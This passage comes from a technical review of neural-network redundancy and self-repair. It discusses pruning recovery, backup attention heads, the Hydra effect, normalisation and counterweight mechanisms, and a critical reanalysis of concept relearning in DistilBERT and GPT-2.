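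Refitting only the later weights, with no other training, gives an idea of how much can be recovered from the surviving neurons. *GRAIL* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations in the unpruned model, found the weighted sums of surviving neurons that best reproduced them, and built these sums into the next layer's weights. For LLaMA-2-7B, this used 128 text sequences and no labels. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. After Wanda, a standard pruning method, removed 50% of the model in whole units, refitting reduced perplexity on the WikiText2 dataset from 171.29 to 18.85.

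Refitting can also restore part of the removed neurons' constant average output, so not all of this gain comes from copies of the lost signals. FLAP, another method that Tang and colleagues tested, already corrects for these averages, and refitting improved its perplexity at 50% pruning only from 16.67 to 13.45. FLAP also selects different units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averages, but it suggests that losing them causes much of the damage in ordinary pruning. At 70% pruning with Wanda, refitting made the model worse, raising perplexity on another dataset, C4, from 508.51 to 2127.03.

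Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, measured how predictable the removed signals were. Their method extends the calculation above to many neurons. The new weights are W_S + W_P·B, where W_S and W_P are the weights on the kept and pruned neurons, and B is the matrix that best predicts the pruned activations from the kept ones. The unexplained share of the variance is again 1 − ρ², where ρ² now measures how well all the kept neurons together predict the pruned contribution. In DeiT-Large, an image classifier, they removed half of the MLP hidden units and half of the dimensions that the attention heads use to match tokens. The kept hidden units could reproduce 47% of what the pruned ones contributed.

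Accuracy fell only from 84.58% to 80.34%, although more than half of that contribution could not be recovered within the layer. Either the classifier barely relied on the missing part, or later layers compensated for it. The only language model in the study was OPT-1.3B, whose perplexity rose from 14.60 to 19.36 after Zhang and Yang removed 30% of its hidden units and refitted the weights.

A good match in one layer also doesn't guarantee that the whole model will perform well, because small errors accumulate. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compares refitting one weight matrix at a time with refitting a whole transformer block. Individual matrices matched their originals about equally well in both cases, but models refitted matrix by matrix usually performed worse. This performance gap was smaller in larger models and negligible at 72 billion parameters.

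### Redundancy in larger models

Experiments that remove units from the model support figures lower than 85%. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) reports removing about 40% of the prunable units in BERT-base with competitive results on several standard tasks. The amount of performance recovered depended partly on the recovery budget after pruning, so the 40% figure does not measure redundancy alone.

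In larger models, some neurons matter far more than others. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that performed almost as well when a random 15% of their neurons were masked, but clearly worse when a selected group of less than 2% was masked. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports the most extreme case on record, in which masking three of more than 1.1 billion neurons made a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. The rest of the network could not make up for the loss of those three neurons with its weights unchanged.

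Cherilyn and Safaai (*Supernodes and Halos*, 2026) found a similar concentration in the MLP hidden units of Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated how much the model's loss would rise if each unit were set to zero. In the median layer, the top 1% of units accounted for 58.7% of the total estimated increase. Removing half of the hidden units, including this top group, raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 800,000, while removing the same number of other units raised it far less.

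They also looked at hidden units in the next layer that draw heavily on the coordinates the top group writes to. At 50% pruning, removing these units first worked slightly better than choosing units by estimated importance, which suggests that they were partly redundant. At 70% pruning it worked much worse, with a perplexity of 1221 compared with 629 for choosing by importance. A unit that is expendable while its counterparts remain can therefore become essential once they are removed.

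The six hidden units that Shilov and colleagues linked to the word "an" show the same effect on a small scale. Removing any one of them barely changed the model's predictions, but removing a particular pair raised the divergence between the new and original predictions from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third unit raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". However, the six units are in six different layers, so removing an early one can change the activations of the later ones. Unless those activations are held fixed, the experiment cannot distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

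For subject-verb agreement, most neurons appear to be irrelevant rather than redundant. Arora and colleagues could reproduce the behavior with about 200 hidden units. When they set those 200 to their average values and kept all the others, the behavior disappeared almost completely. If the other units had contained a copy that later layers were already using, the behavior would have survived.

### Specialised neurons

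If all neurons served every task equally, pruning could not remove one ability without harming the rest in proportion. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to do so. Their method, selective pruning, gives each neuron the score

score = (mean |activation| on text to forget) / (mean |activation| on text to retain + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They pruned the highest-scoring 2% of MLP hidden units, computed the scores again and repeated this up to 50 times. Rescoring worked slightly better than pruning everything at once, and one of their reasons for doing it was that backup components can become active after a cut.

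When pruning targeted computer code in OPT-6.7B, accuracy at predicting code had fallen by about 80% by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. At a milder setting, accuracy fell by 35% on code and 5% on general text. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, as expected if related skills share neurons. The table gives the largest gap between the drops in accuracy on code and on general text, in percentage points, for hidden units and for "attention neurons", which are single dimensions of an attention head's output.

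| Model | Pruning MLP hidden units | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training. Pochinkov and Schoots expected dropout to spread information over more neurons and make abilities harder to separate. Their results suggested the opposite, and they proposed that dropout makes neurons more specialised. This is still a guess, because the models also differ in other ways, including their training data.

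Specialised neurons can still be redundant with one another. A duplicate of a code neuron has the same activations and therefore the same score, so selective pruning removes both at about the same time. Likewise, when Lo and colleagues pruned the top half of neurons by saliency, they also removed any exact duplicates of the strongest place-name neurons. Any redundancy that remained must have been in neurons that responded more weakly, or in combinations of neurons that individually hardly responded at all.

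Pochinkov and Schoots did not retrain their pruned models because of the compute required. The drop in accuracy on code shows that the remaining network could not predict code well with its existing weights, but the surviving neurons may still have held information about code that later layers were not using.

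## Compensation that appears without retraining

When a component is removed, a redundant copy keeps making the same contribution as before, whereas in self-repair the surviving components change their outputs. Researchers measure self-repair by comparing the removed component's original contribution with how much the model's performance drops without it.

### Measuring self-repair

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so if the final normalisation is held fixed, the logit of the correct next token is a sum of terms, one from each component. A component's term is called its direct effect. It excludes any influence the component has through later components that read its output.

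Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and computed

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit. Its output on unrelated text contributes about 0, so ΔDE is −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

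The result can exceed the head's direct effect, meaning the model predicts that token better without the head. It can also be negative for a helpful head, meaning later components work worse once the head is gone. The measure can't assess compensation for a head that helps only by supplying information to later heads, because that head's direct effect is 0, which leaves no direct loss to compare with the outcome.

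Many heads in Pythia-1B showed partial self-repair on average over a million tokens of general text. Rushing and Nanda found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. But the amount varied enormously from token to token. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect did little to predict how much removing the head would harm the model's performance. A figure such as 60% therefore describes either one head on one token or an average of widely varying values.

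### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on a task called indirect object identification. In a prompt such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the right continuation is "Anna". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, the model could still do the task, because other heads that had mattered little began copying the name. They called these backup name movers. They suspected that dropout was responsible, since switching off random activations during training would favor models with redundant parts.

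In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, they ablated one layer's attention or MLP output at the last token by replacing it with that layer's output on 15 other prompts, one at a time. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer before and after the ablation.

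For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least that large, because the ablation may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention output of layer 18 made the attention output of layer 20 contribute much more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLPs, which lower the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

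At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This "Hydra effect" was most predictable for layer 23, where the direct effect of the ablated attention output accounted for 92% of the variation in the response. Almost all of the response to that ablation came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less than usual. Other attention layers contributed very little, and played a larger part only when the ablated layer was earlier.

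Self-repair can arise in models trained without dropout, but this does not show whether dropout adds to self-repair in models trained with it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component and so favor models that still work when this happens.

### The hand-off in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues re-examined the name movers in 2026 and measured how function shifts between heads. They used the answer margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name in the prompt. The table divides GPT-2 small's 144 heads into groups and shows how much each group contributed directly to the margin before and after the three name movers were ablated.

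| | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Answer margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The groups do not add up to the margin because other parts of the model also contribute to it.)

The backups' contribution roughly tripled, and the right name's margin fell by only 0.28, although the name movers had been contributing 2.52. The known backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads had reduced the margin on balance, and their total contribution rose by slightly more than the backups' did. This total does not show whether some of these heads began to increase the margin or others stopped reducing it.

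To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had grown, perhaps because heads in later layers responded to the freezing. In a noisy control, freezing eight randomly chosen heads lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

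Removing the backups gives clearer evidence. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. On average, ablating a single backup lowered the margin by about 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.10 once the name movers were gone. This larger effect is what we would expect from a functional replacement, though the backups are only a partial one.

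### Three mechanisms that can hide the same loss

Removing the head that contributes 0.5 causes a drop of only 0.2. Any of three mechanisms could explain the 0.3 difference, and they have very different implications for whether another component took over the head's work.

One is normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when a removal shortens the residual stream. Let S be the number by which the model divides the stream before it computes its logits, and S′ the usually smaller number after the removal. For a head in the last layer with no other component after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

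Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Then

Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

Rescaling alone recovers nearly 60% of the loss, without a response from any head or MLP. But it also raises the logits of competing tokens, so the correct token's lead recovers less than its logit does. If the strongest competitor had a logit of 10 and the head did not affect it, that logit rises to 10.2. The correct token's lead shrinks from 5 to 4.59, a loss of 0.41. Normalisation therefore appears to contribute more when self-repair is measured on a single logit than when it is measured on the margin between two tokens.

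Rushing and Nanda could isolate this mechanism in Pythia models, which compute attention and the MLP of each layer in parallel. Only the final normalisation comes after the last layer's heads, so any self-repair of those heads must come from rescaling. They studied one such head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. S fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they set it to zero. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

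The second mechanism is anti-erasure, in which a later component stops cancelling a signal because the signal is gone. Suppose a hidden unit in a later MLP reads the head's output and contributes −0.3 to the same logit. Together, the head and the unit contribute 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Without the head, the unit contributes 0, so the logit falls by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda traced the late MLPs' part in self-repair to individual hidden units. They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and, on the tokens where that MLP repaired the most, identified the hidden unit that contributed most to the repair. That unit had usually been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP as a whole was raising it. A few units could have a large effect. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP has 11,008 hidden units, the strongest repairing unit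 alone offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined.

These few units are only part of the response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the hidden units in the last MLP changed their direct effects slightly, and that these changes largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, unlike in the three smaller models they examined, only the unit that compensated most had typically been lowering the correct logit.

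The units responsible also differed from one text to another. For the same head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens with the most self-repair and, for each one, listed the ten hidden units in the last MLP that repaired most. No unit was on the list for more than 16% of those tokens. Some units did recur far more often than the 0.3% expected by chance in an MLP with 3,072 hidden units, but a search for a single unit that compensates for a lost component could still find a different one on every prompt.

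In the third mechanism, a later head contributes 0 while the original head is intact and 0.3 once it is removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can perform the same operation, and that the first to do it also writes a signal that stops later heads from repeating it. Removing the first head would also remove the signal, so a later head would perform the operation.

Some of their observations fit this idea. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in the intact model, so they do not act only as backups. They also began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. In GPT-2 medium, one head contributed less to the correct logit when its own output was added to its input, as if the operation had already taken place. However, heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence did not seem to be self-repaired. Rushing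 and Nanda call that observation anecdotal and the hypothesis speculative.

Anti-erasure and an activated backup look the same in a freezing test, but a second ablation separates them:

| In the example | Contribution before and after the head's removal | Cost of freezing it at its earlier output | Cost of ablating it as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-erasure unit | −0.3, then 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Backup head | 0, then 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

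In both cases the model's resilience depends on a component changing its output, so freezing that component brings back the full loss. Only the backup does anything useful after the change. McGrath and colleagues make a similar distinction using a toy model whose output is the sum of a variable x and a response f. If f always cancels x, the output is 0 with or without x. If f switches on only when x is missing, the output keeps its full value. Removing x doesn't change the output in either case, but the first model never passed the signal on.

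### Whether ablation recruits anything new

Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation recruits no new components. They attribute apparent self-repair to components that already opposed the removed signal, and whose opposition weakens in fixed proportion to the signal.

One experiment used a single task in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The model reads a factual statement and answers "true" or "false", and each true statement is paired with a false one that differs in one detail. In every model, one or two MLP hidden units, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

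Instead of deleting the core's signal, they varied it. The setting, or dose, is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the value given to the core unit, m is the midpoint between its normal values on the two partner statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the current statement. Suppose a core unit outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the unit at 6 gives λ = 1, setting it to 4 gives λ = 0 and removes the distinction, and setting it to 2 gives λ = −1 and replaces the signal with its opposite.

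On this scale, ordinary ablations give uneven doses. Zero ablation of the same unit gives λ = −2 for the true statement, which pushes the unit further toward "false" than a false statement would, and λ = +2 for the false statement, which strengthens the correct signal. Resample ablation with another statement from the task gives roughly 1 or −1, depending on which statement is drawn. Even mean ablation, which is neutral on average, produced doses as extreme as 5.1 when a pair's two values were close together. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such differences explain much of the apparent noise in self-repair.

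For each later unit, they measured how much it supported the correct verdict at each dose. They did this by giving the unit the activation that it had on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recording how much of the verdict's margin disappeared. The results approximately followed a straight line:

E = own + γλ

E is the unit's support for the correct verdict, and is negative if the unit works against it. The constant "own" is the part of E that does not depend on the core, and γ is the strength of the unit's link to the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, whose support rises as the core's signal weakens, while a unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

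Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, each of which was a hidden unit, a single channel of an attention head, or a combination of these found by matrix decomposition. Hidden units made up 54 of them. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The 52 to 16 split is weak evidence about models in general, because the directions were selected for having output weights that favored or disfavored words about truth and falsity.

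The response is only approximately linear. A straight line fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the measurements at ½ and −½, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the response bends slightly. It also flattens out beyond a dose of −1 for most units. The evidence therefore favors a smooth, graded response within the normal range of activations.

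Release is also different from replacement, as the fitted values for one prominent counterweight in each model show.

| Model | own | γ | E, intact (λ = 1) | E, signal removed (λ = 0) | E, signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2 | −0.195 | −0.653 | −0.848 | −0.195 | 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
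| Mistral | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | 0.005 |

All four counterweights still push the model away from the correct verdict when the core's signal is removed. They push less strongly than before, which helps the model, but they do not take over the core's function. They support the correct verdict only when the signal is reversed, and the one in Qwen2.5 does so only when the reversal is stronger than any normal activation would produce. Some weaker counterweights in Llama-3, however, begin to support the correct verdict before the signal is fully removed.

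### Standing opposition and dormant backups

Gong and colleagues give a fairly similar account, though they word it differently, describing backups as components that may be dormant in the intact model and become important after a removal. In the toy network with units A and B, B's output on a place name is p − q × (A's output), which is the same kind of straight line, with own = p and γ = −q. In the self-repairing version, p and q are both 1, so B outputs 0 in the intact network and 1 when A is cut. B looks dormant in the intact network because its two inputs cancel, but its link to A exists before the cut, and B replaces A afterward.

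A unit would contradict Ahmad and colleagues' account if it stayed inactive while the signal weakened and switched on only below some threshold. Gong and colleagues' own measurements show little sign of such a switch. As they reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating a backup rose in almost equal increments, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, and several switches with different thresholds could average out to a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a unit that has almost no link to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

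They also tested their law on the name movers by varying the signal in two of the three and examining ten heads in later layers of GPT-2 small. Seven followed the law, and all were counterweights. Four of these seven are among the eight documented backup name movers, so at least half of those backups appear to have a standing link to the heads they back up.

The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a different kind of head, which earlier research had found to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13. Gong and colleagues count the suppressing head among the other 133, and a drop in its suppression may explain much of the shift in that group. Another head in the last layer did not fit a straight line until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the suppressing head, to which it was largely responding. Its response then became nearly straight. Compensating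 components can therefore affect one another, which makes it hard to measure how much each contributes.

The evidence on head 6 of layer 10 is mixed. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they ablated the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of only −0.012 for it, too small to distinguish from zero. The results need not conflict, since one group removed three name movers and the other altered two, and they measured different effects. With different reference values, all ten heads passed Ahmad and colleagues' test.

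The evidence for a general law remains narrow. The main experiments cover one task, with the answer read at a single token, and the GPT-2 test adds ten heads in one small model. In these experiments, the counterweights do not seem to come from instruction tuning, since the ones that Ahmad and colleagues compared responded the same way in the base versions of the four models. A model's weights also give some indication of how strongly a unit is linked to the core.

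The new account has not shown that nothing takes over. A fixed link and a functional replacement can coexist, as they do in unit B. Whether a released component now supports the answer depends on its contribution after the cut. By that test, the documented backups in GPT-2 small support the answer and the four prominent counterweights do not.

### How much of the repair is normalisation

The published estimates of normalisation's share differ widely, mainly because they are shares of different things.

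| | Intervention | Quantity explained | Normalisation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output with its output on other text | The head's direct effect on one logit | About 30% |
| Gong and colleagues | Set three name movers to zero | Growth in the backups' importance | About 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Swap the core's signal toward its opposite | Change in a later unit's support for the verdict | At most 4.5% |

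Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure is the roughest. In places they describe it as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's direct effect. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the self-repair, while 30% of the self-repair is 0.09. They also used only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, and capped each token's share between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating. They advise against treating the result as precise.

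Gong and colleagues repeated their analysis with the normalisation factors fixed at their values in the intact model. They measured the growth in each head's importance with conditional co-ablation, which compares the effect of ablating a head before and after the name movers are removed. The backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while other heads' importance fell on average, so the backups stood out more. Rescaling therefore cannot be the main reason that the backups become important.

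Ahmad and colleagues measured their upper limit on three hidden units, one each in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, and found it was 0.6% within the normal range of activations. They also argue that rescaling, whatever its size, cannot turn a unit that opposes the verdict into one that supports it, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. But their tests swapped signals instead of removing them, so the residual stream did not have to get shorter, and in some tests it got longer. They say the 4.5% limit does not carry over to deletion.

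The two larger figures are the better guide to pruning because pruning deletes components. Of the ablation variants, zero ablation changed the length of the residual stream most consistently. But those figures come from removing only one to three heads. Lo and colleagues pruned half of DistilBERT's neurons at once, which may have removed many of the components that could have compensated. The model's performance collapsed, so any self-repair was far too weak to preserve the ability without retraining.

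## Relearning after pruning in DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2

Lo and colleagues attribute the recovery during retraining to surviving neurons, many of them in earlier layers, that relearned the removed concept. Their scores clearly show the recovery, but their explanation is much less certain because the experiment lacks some important controls and one of the layer tables appears to contain an error.

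### Models, cut and retraining

The experiment used three models. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and processes a whole sentence at once. DistilGPT2, which has 82 million, and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so they label each word using only that word and the ones before it. This makes labeling harder when the useful context comes later, as in "Jordan scored twice", where the evidence that Jordan is a person follows the name.

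Lo and colleagues describe their GPT-2 as the version with 1.5 billion parameters, which has 48 layers. However, their results cover 12 layers plus the input vectors, which fits the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters. The experiments therefore seem to cover only small models.

They fine-tuned each model on CoNLL-2003 for three epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which contains 14,987 English sentences with 23,499 labelled names, 7,140 of them places. They then ranked all of each model's neurons by saliency for place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained each model on the same data for eight more epochs, measuring its performance every two epochs. As a control, they pruned a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons.

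The table shows F1 at each stage. The scores for all names after the place-name and random cuts are averages of three runs, and the others appear to come from single runs.

| Model and neurons cut | Names tested | Intact | Just after cut | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 6 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place names | All | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
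| DistilBERT, place names | Places | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.941 | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| DistilBERT, person names | All | 0.938 | 0.037 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| DistilBERT, person names | Persons | 0.965 | 0.020 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| DistilGPT2, place names | All | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random | All | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.436 | 0.453 |

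Two epochs of retraining restored about 98% of the F1 that DistilBERT lost when its place-name neurons were pruned. The model then improved slowly and ended slightly below its original score. Pruning its person-name neurons gave almost the same pattern. DistilGPT2 lost little F1 and finished well above its original score. Lo and colleagues report no F1 scores for GPT-2, so only the results from the two smaller models support their claim that performance recovers.

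They also tested whether a broad concept returns after pruning neurons associated with its narrower concepts. They pruned half of DistilBERT's neurons using the labels for American, Mexican and Canadian origin, then measured saliency for the parent label, North American origin. They conclude that the parent concept came back, "albeit not to a significant extent". After retraining, most layers had an average saliency between 0.45 and 0.65. Saliency scores are ranks that average about 0.51 for any concept, so scores in this range don't indicate recovery. This test has no F1 scores that could show whether the concept returned.

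### The cut damaged much more than place names

Place names make up about 30% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set (1,668 of 5,648). DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.034, whereas it would have fallen only to about 0.77 if the model had missed every place name but labelled the other names as well as before. F1 fell by about 95% on place names and 96% on all names. Lo and colleagues say the drop was even more pronounced for place names, but this is true only of recall.

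The precision behind that score was 0.019 and the recall was 0.147. On the test set of 46,435 tokens, this would mean that about 830 of the pruned model's nearly 44,000 answers were correct. The model was apparently marking almost every token as a name because it could no longer tell names from ordinary words. A model that had only forgotten place names would have left them unmarked or given them the wrong type.

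Some of this damage may have been easy to undo. If losing the pruned neurons' constant average outputs made the model predict the same label for nearly every token, retraining could have corrected this by adjusting some biases. Retraining only the biases and measuring F1 again would show how much of the jump from 0.034 to 0.915 came from this correction.

Random pruning is the only control for which neurons were removed, and its result counts against the idea that the salient neurons were the important ones. In DistilGPT2, pruning the neurons that responded most to place names lowered F1 by 0.049, while pruning the same number at random lowered it by 0.224. The salient neurons in this model therefore seem to have mattered less for labelling names than a random selection did. Lo and colleagues say that the result "aligns with expectations", because random neurons probably do not capture coherent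 concepts that are critical for the task. But if so, removing them should have done less damage.

Recovery was faster in absolute terms after the random cut, although they describe it as slower. F1 rose by 0.111 in the first two epochs, compared with 0.069 after the place-name cut. The randomly pruned model started with a lower F1 score and still had a lower one after eight epochs.

There was no random control for DistilBERT. Its collapse may be due to the loss of the place-name neurons, but removing any half of its neurons might have had a similar effect.

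### What retraining added

Retraining showed the pruned DistilBERT 7,140 labelled examples of place names in each of two epochs. A network that had lost all knowledge of place names could also have learned from these examples. DistilBERT had needed only three epochs of the same data to learn the task in the first place. Lo and colleagues do not report how well it performed after two epochs of that original training, so their results do not show that relearning was faster than learning.

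A pruned network may be able to do well without retaining any of its old ability. Lo and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks pruned at random and trained from scratch can match the accuracy of full networks. One could test whether the first round of fine-tuning helps recovery by pruning the same neurons from a DistilBERT that had never been trained on CoNLL-2003, then training it on that dataset for two epochs. If it also reached an F1 of 0.915, the recovery would not depend on anything the model had learned about the task before pruning.

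Another option is to leave the removed material out of retraining. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) did this with image classifiers that had been made to forget particular training images. Accuracy on those images was around 50% after unlearning, and fine-tuning on only the remaining images brought it back to nearly 100%. The equivalent for place names would be to retrain DistilBERT on sentences with only persons and organisations labelled, excluding place names from the loss so that training did not teach the model to ignore them. Recovery on place names would then be much better evidence that the surviving network still held information about them.

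Deeb and Roger propose a similar test for facts that someone has tried to remove from a language model. An attacker retrains the model on some of the facts and checks whether it also recovers others that could not be inferred from the first set. The test is harder to apply to a concept such as place names, because a model that relearns some city names can reasonably generalise to others.

Extra training is also the most likely explanation for DistilGPT2's improvement. The intact model had three epochs of fine-tuning, while the final pruned model had eleven, and the pruned model's F1 was still rising when training ended. Even the randomly pruned model finished slightly above its starting point. Lo and colleagues suggest that pruning followed by retraining could improve performance, but they did not give an intact model the same eight extra epochs, which might have raised its F1 above 0.507.

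### Whether the pruned neurons grew back

Lo and colleagues set the selected weights to zero, but they do not say that they kept them at zero during retraining. Ordinary training can change a weight of zero like any other. If the pruned neurons' weights became nonzero again, those neurons may have recovered some of their functions themselves, without other neurons taking over those functions.

Suppose a neuron computes h = w·x, the next layer multiplies h by v, and the output should be 1 when x is 1. With the error measured as ½(1 − vw)², its gradients are

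∂E/∂w = −v(1 − vw)

∂E/∂v = −w(1 − vw)

If pruning sets w to 0 and leaves v at 1, the gradient for w is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and v held fixed, w grows to 0.1 after one step and to about 0.65 after ten. If pruning sets both weights to 0, both gradients are 0, so neither weight changes. Whether a pruned neuron can recover depends on which of its weights the researchers set to 0 and whether they held those weights at 0.

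Some pruned weights could have regrown to an ordinary size during the two epochs of retraining. With eight sentences per batch, two epochs took about 3,750 steps. The AdamW optimiser typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate was at most 0.00002. A weight could therefore move by about 0.07 if every step went in the same direction, while the weights in BERT's matrices have a typical size of 0.02 at the start of training.

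The paper gives conflicting evidence about whether pruned neurons kept a constant output during retraining. Its abstract describes tracking saliency and similarity "in pruned neurons during retraining", and its pseudocode computes similarity only for neurons in the pruned set. These measurements would make little sense if the pruned neurons still had a constant output. But the discussion of the results refers to the concept moving to "remaining neurons", and a figure caption describes pruned neurons as ones that "do not activate". In the version that Lo and colleagues published in August 2024, the abstract still refers to pruned neurons. The paper links to two general tools, NeuroX and seqeval, which computes F1, but not to code for the experiment itself.

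One could resolve this by setting the originally pruned weights to zero again after retraining. If F1 stayed at 0.928, the surviving neurons would be enough to produce that score, whereas a large drop would mean that the model relied on pruned neurons that had become active again during retraining.

### Whether the concept moved to earlier layers

Lo and colleagues argue that retraining moved the concept from later layers to earlier ones. Their main evidence is each layer's share of the neurons with a saliency above 0.5. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share fell from 22.08% to 8.98%, and layer 4 ended with the largest share.

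But the last layer had also lost the most neurons. The pruned half consisted of the neurons that had scored above 0.5, so about 22.08% of the 2,688 pruned neurons, or about 594, came from the last layer. That left about 174 of its 768 neurons, so the layer would have a small share even if most of them responded strongly to place names.

A fairer measure is the percentage of each layer's surviving neurons that are salient. The estimates below assume that the second ranking did not include the pruned neurons, and that half of the 2,688 survivors, or 1,344, counted as salient. The last layer has 8.98% of these salient neurons, or about 121, which is 69% of its 174 survivors. If the total number of salient neurons were different, all the estimates in the last column would change by the same factor and their order would stay the same.

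| Layer | Share of salient neurons, intact | Share after retraining | Estimated survivors | Salient, % of layer when intact | Salient, % of survivors after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input vectors) | 12.28% | 8.98% | 438 | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 11.36% | 13.47% | 463 | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 10.35% | 16.25% | 490 | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 11.41% | 16.25% | 461 | 40% | 47% |
| 4 | 13.51% | 20.11% | 405 | 47% | 67% |
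| 5 | 19.01% | 15.98% | 257 | 67% | 84% |
| 6 | 22.08% | 8.98% | 174 | 77% | 69% |

By this measure, layers 5 and 6 still have the highest percentages. The peak moves one layer earlier and layer 4 gains noticeably, so there may have been a small shift toward the middle of the model. Any such shift is much smaller than it appears from the shares, and it does not extend to the input vectors or layer 1.

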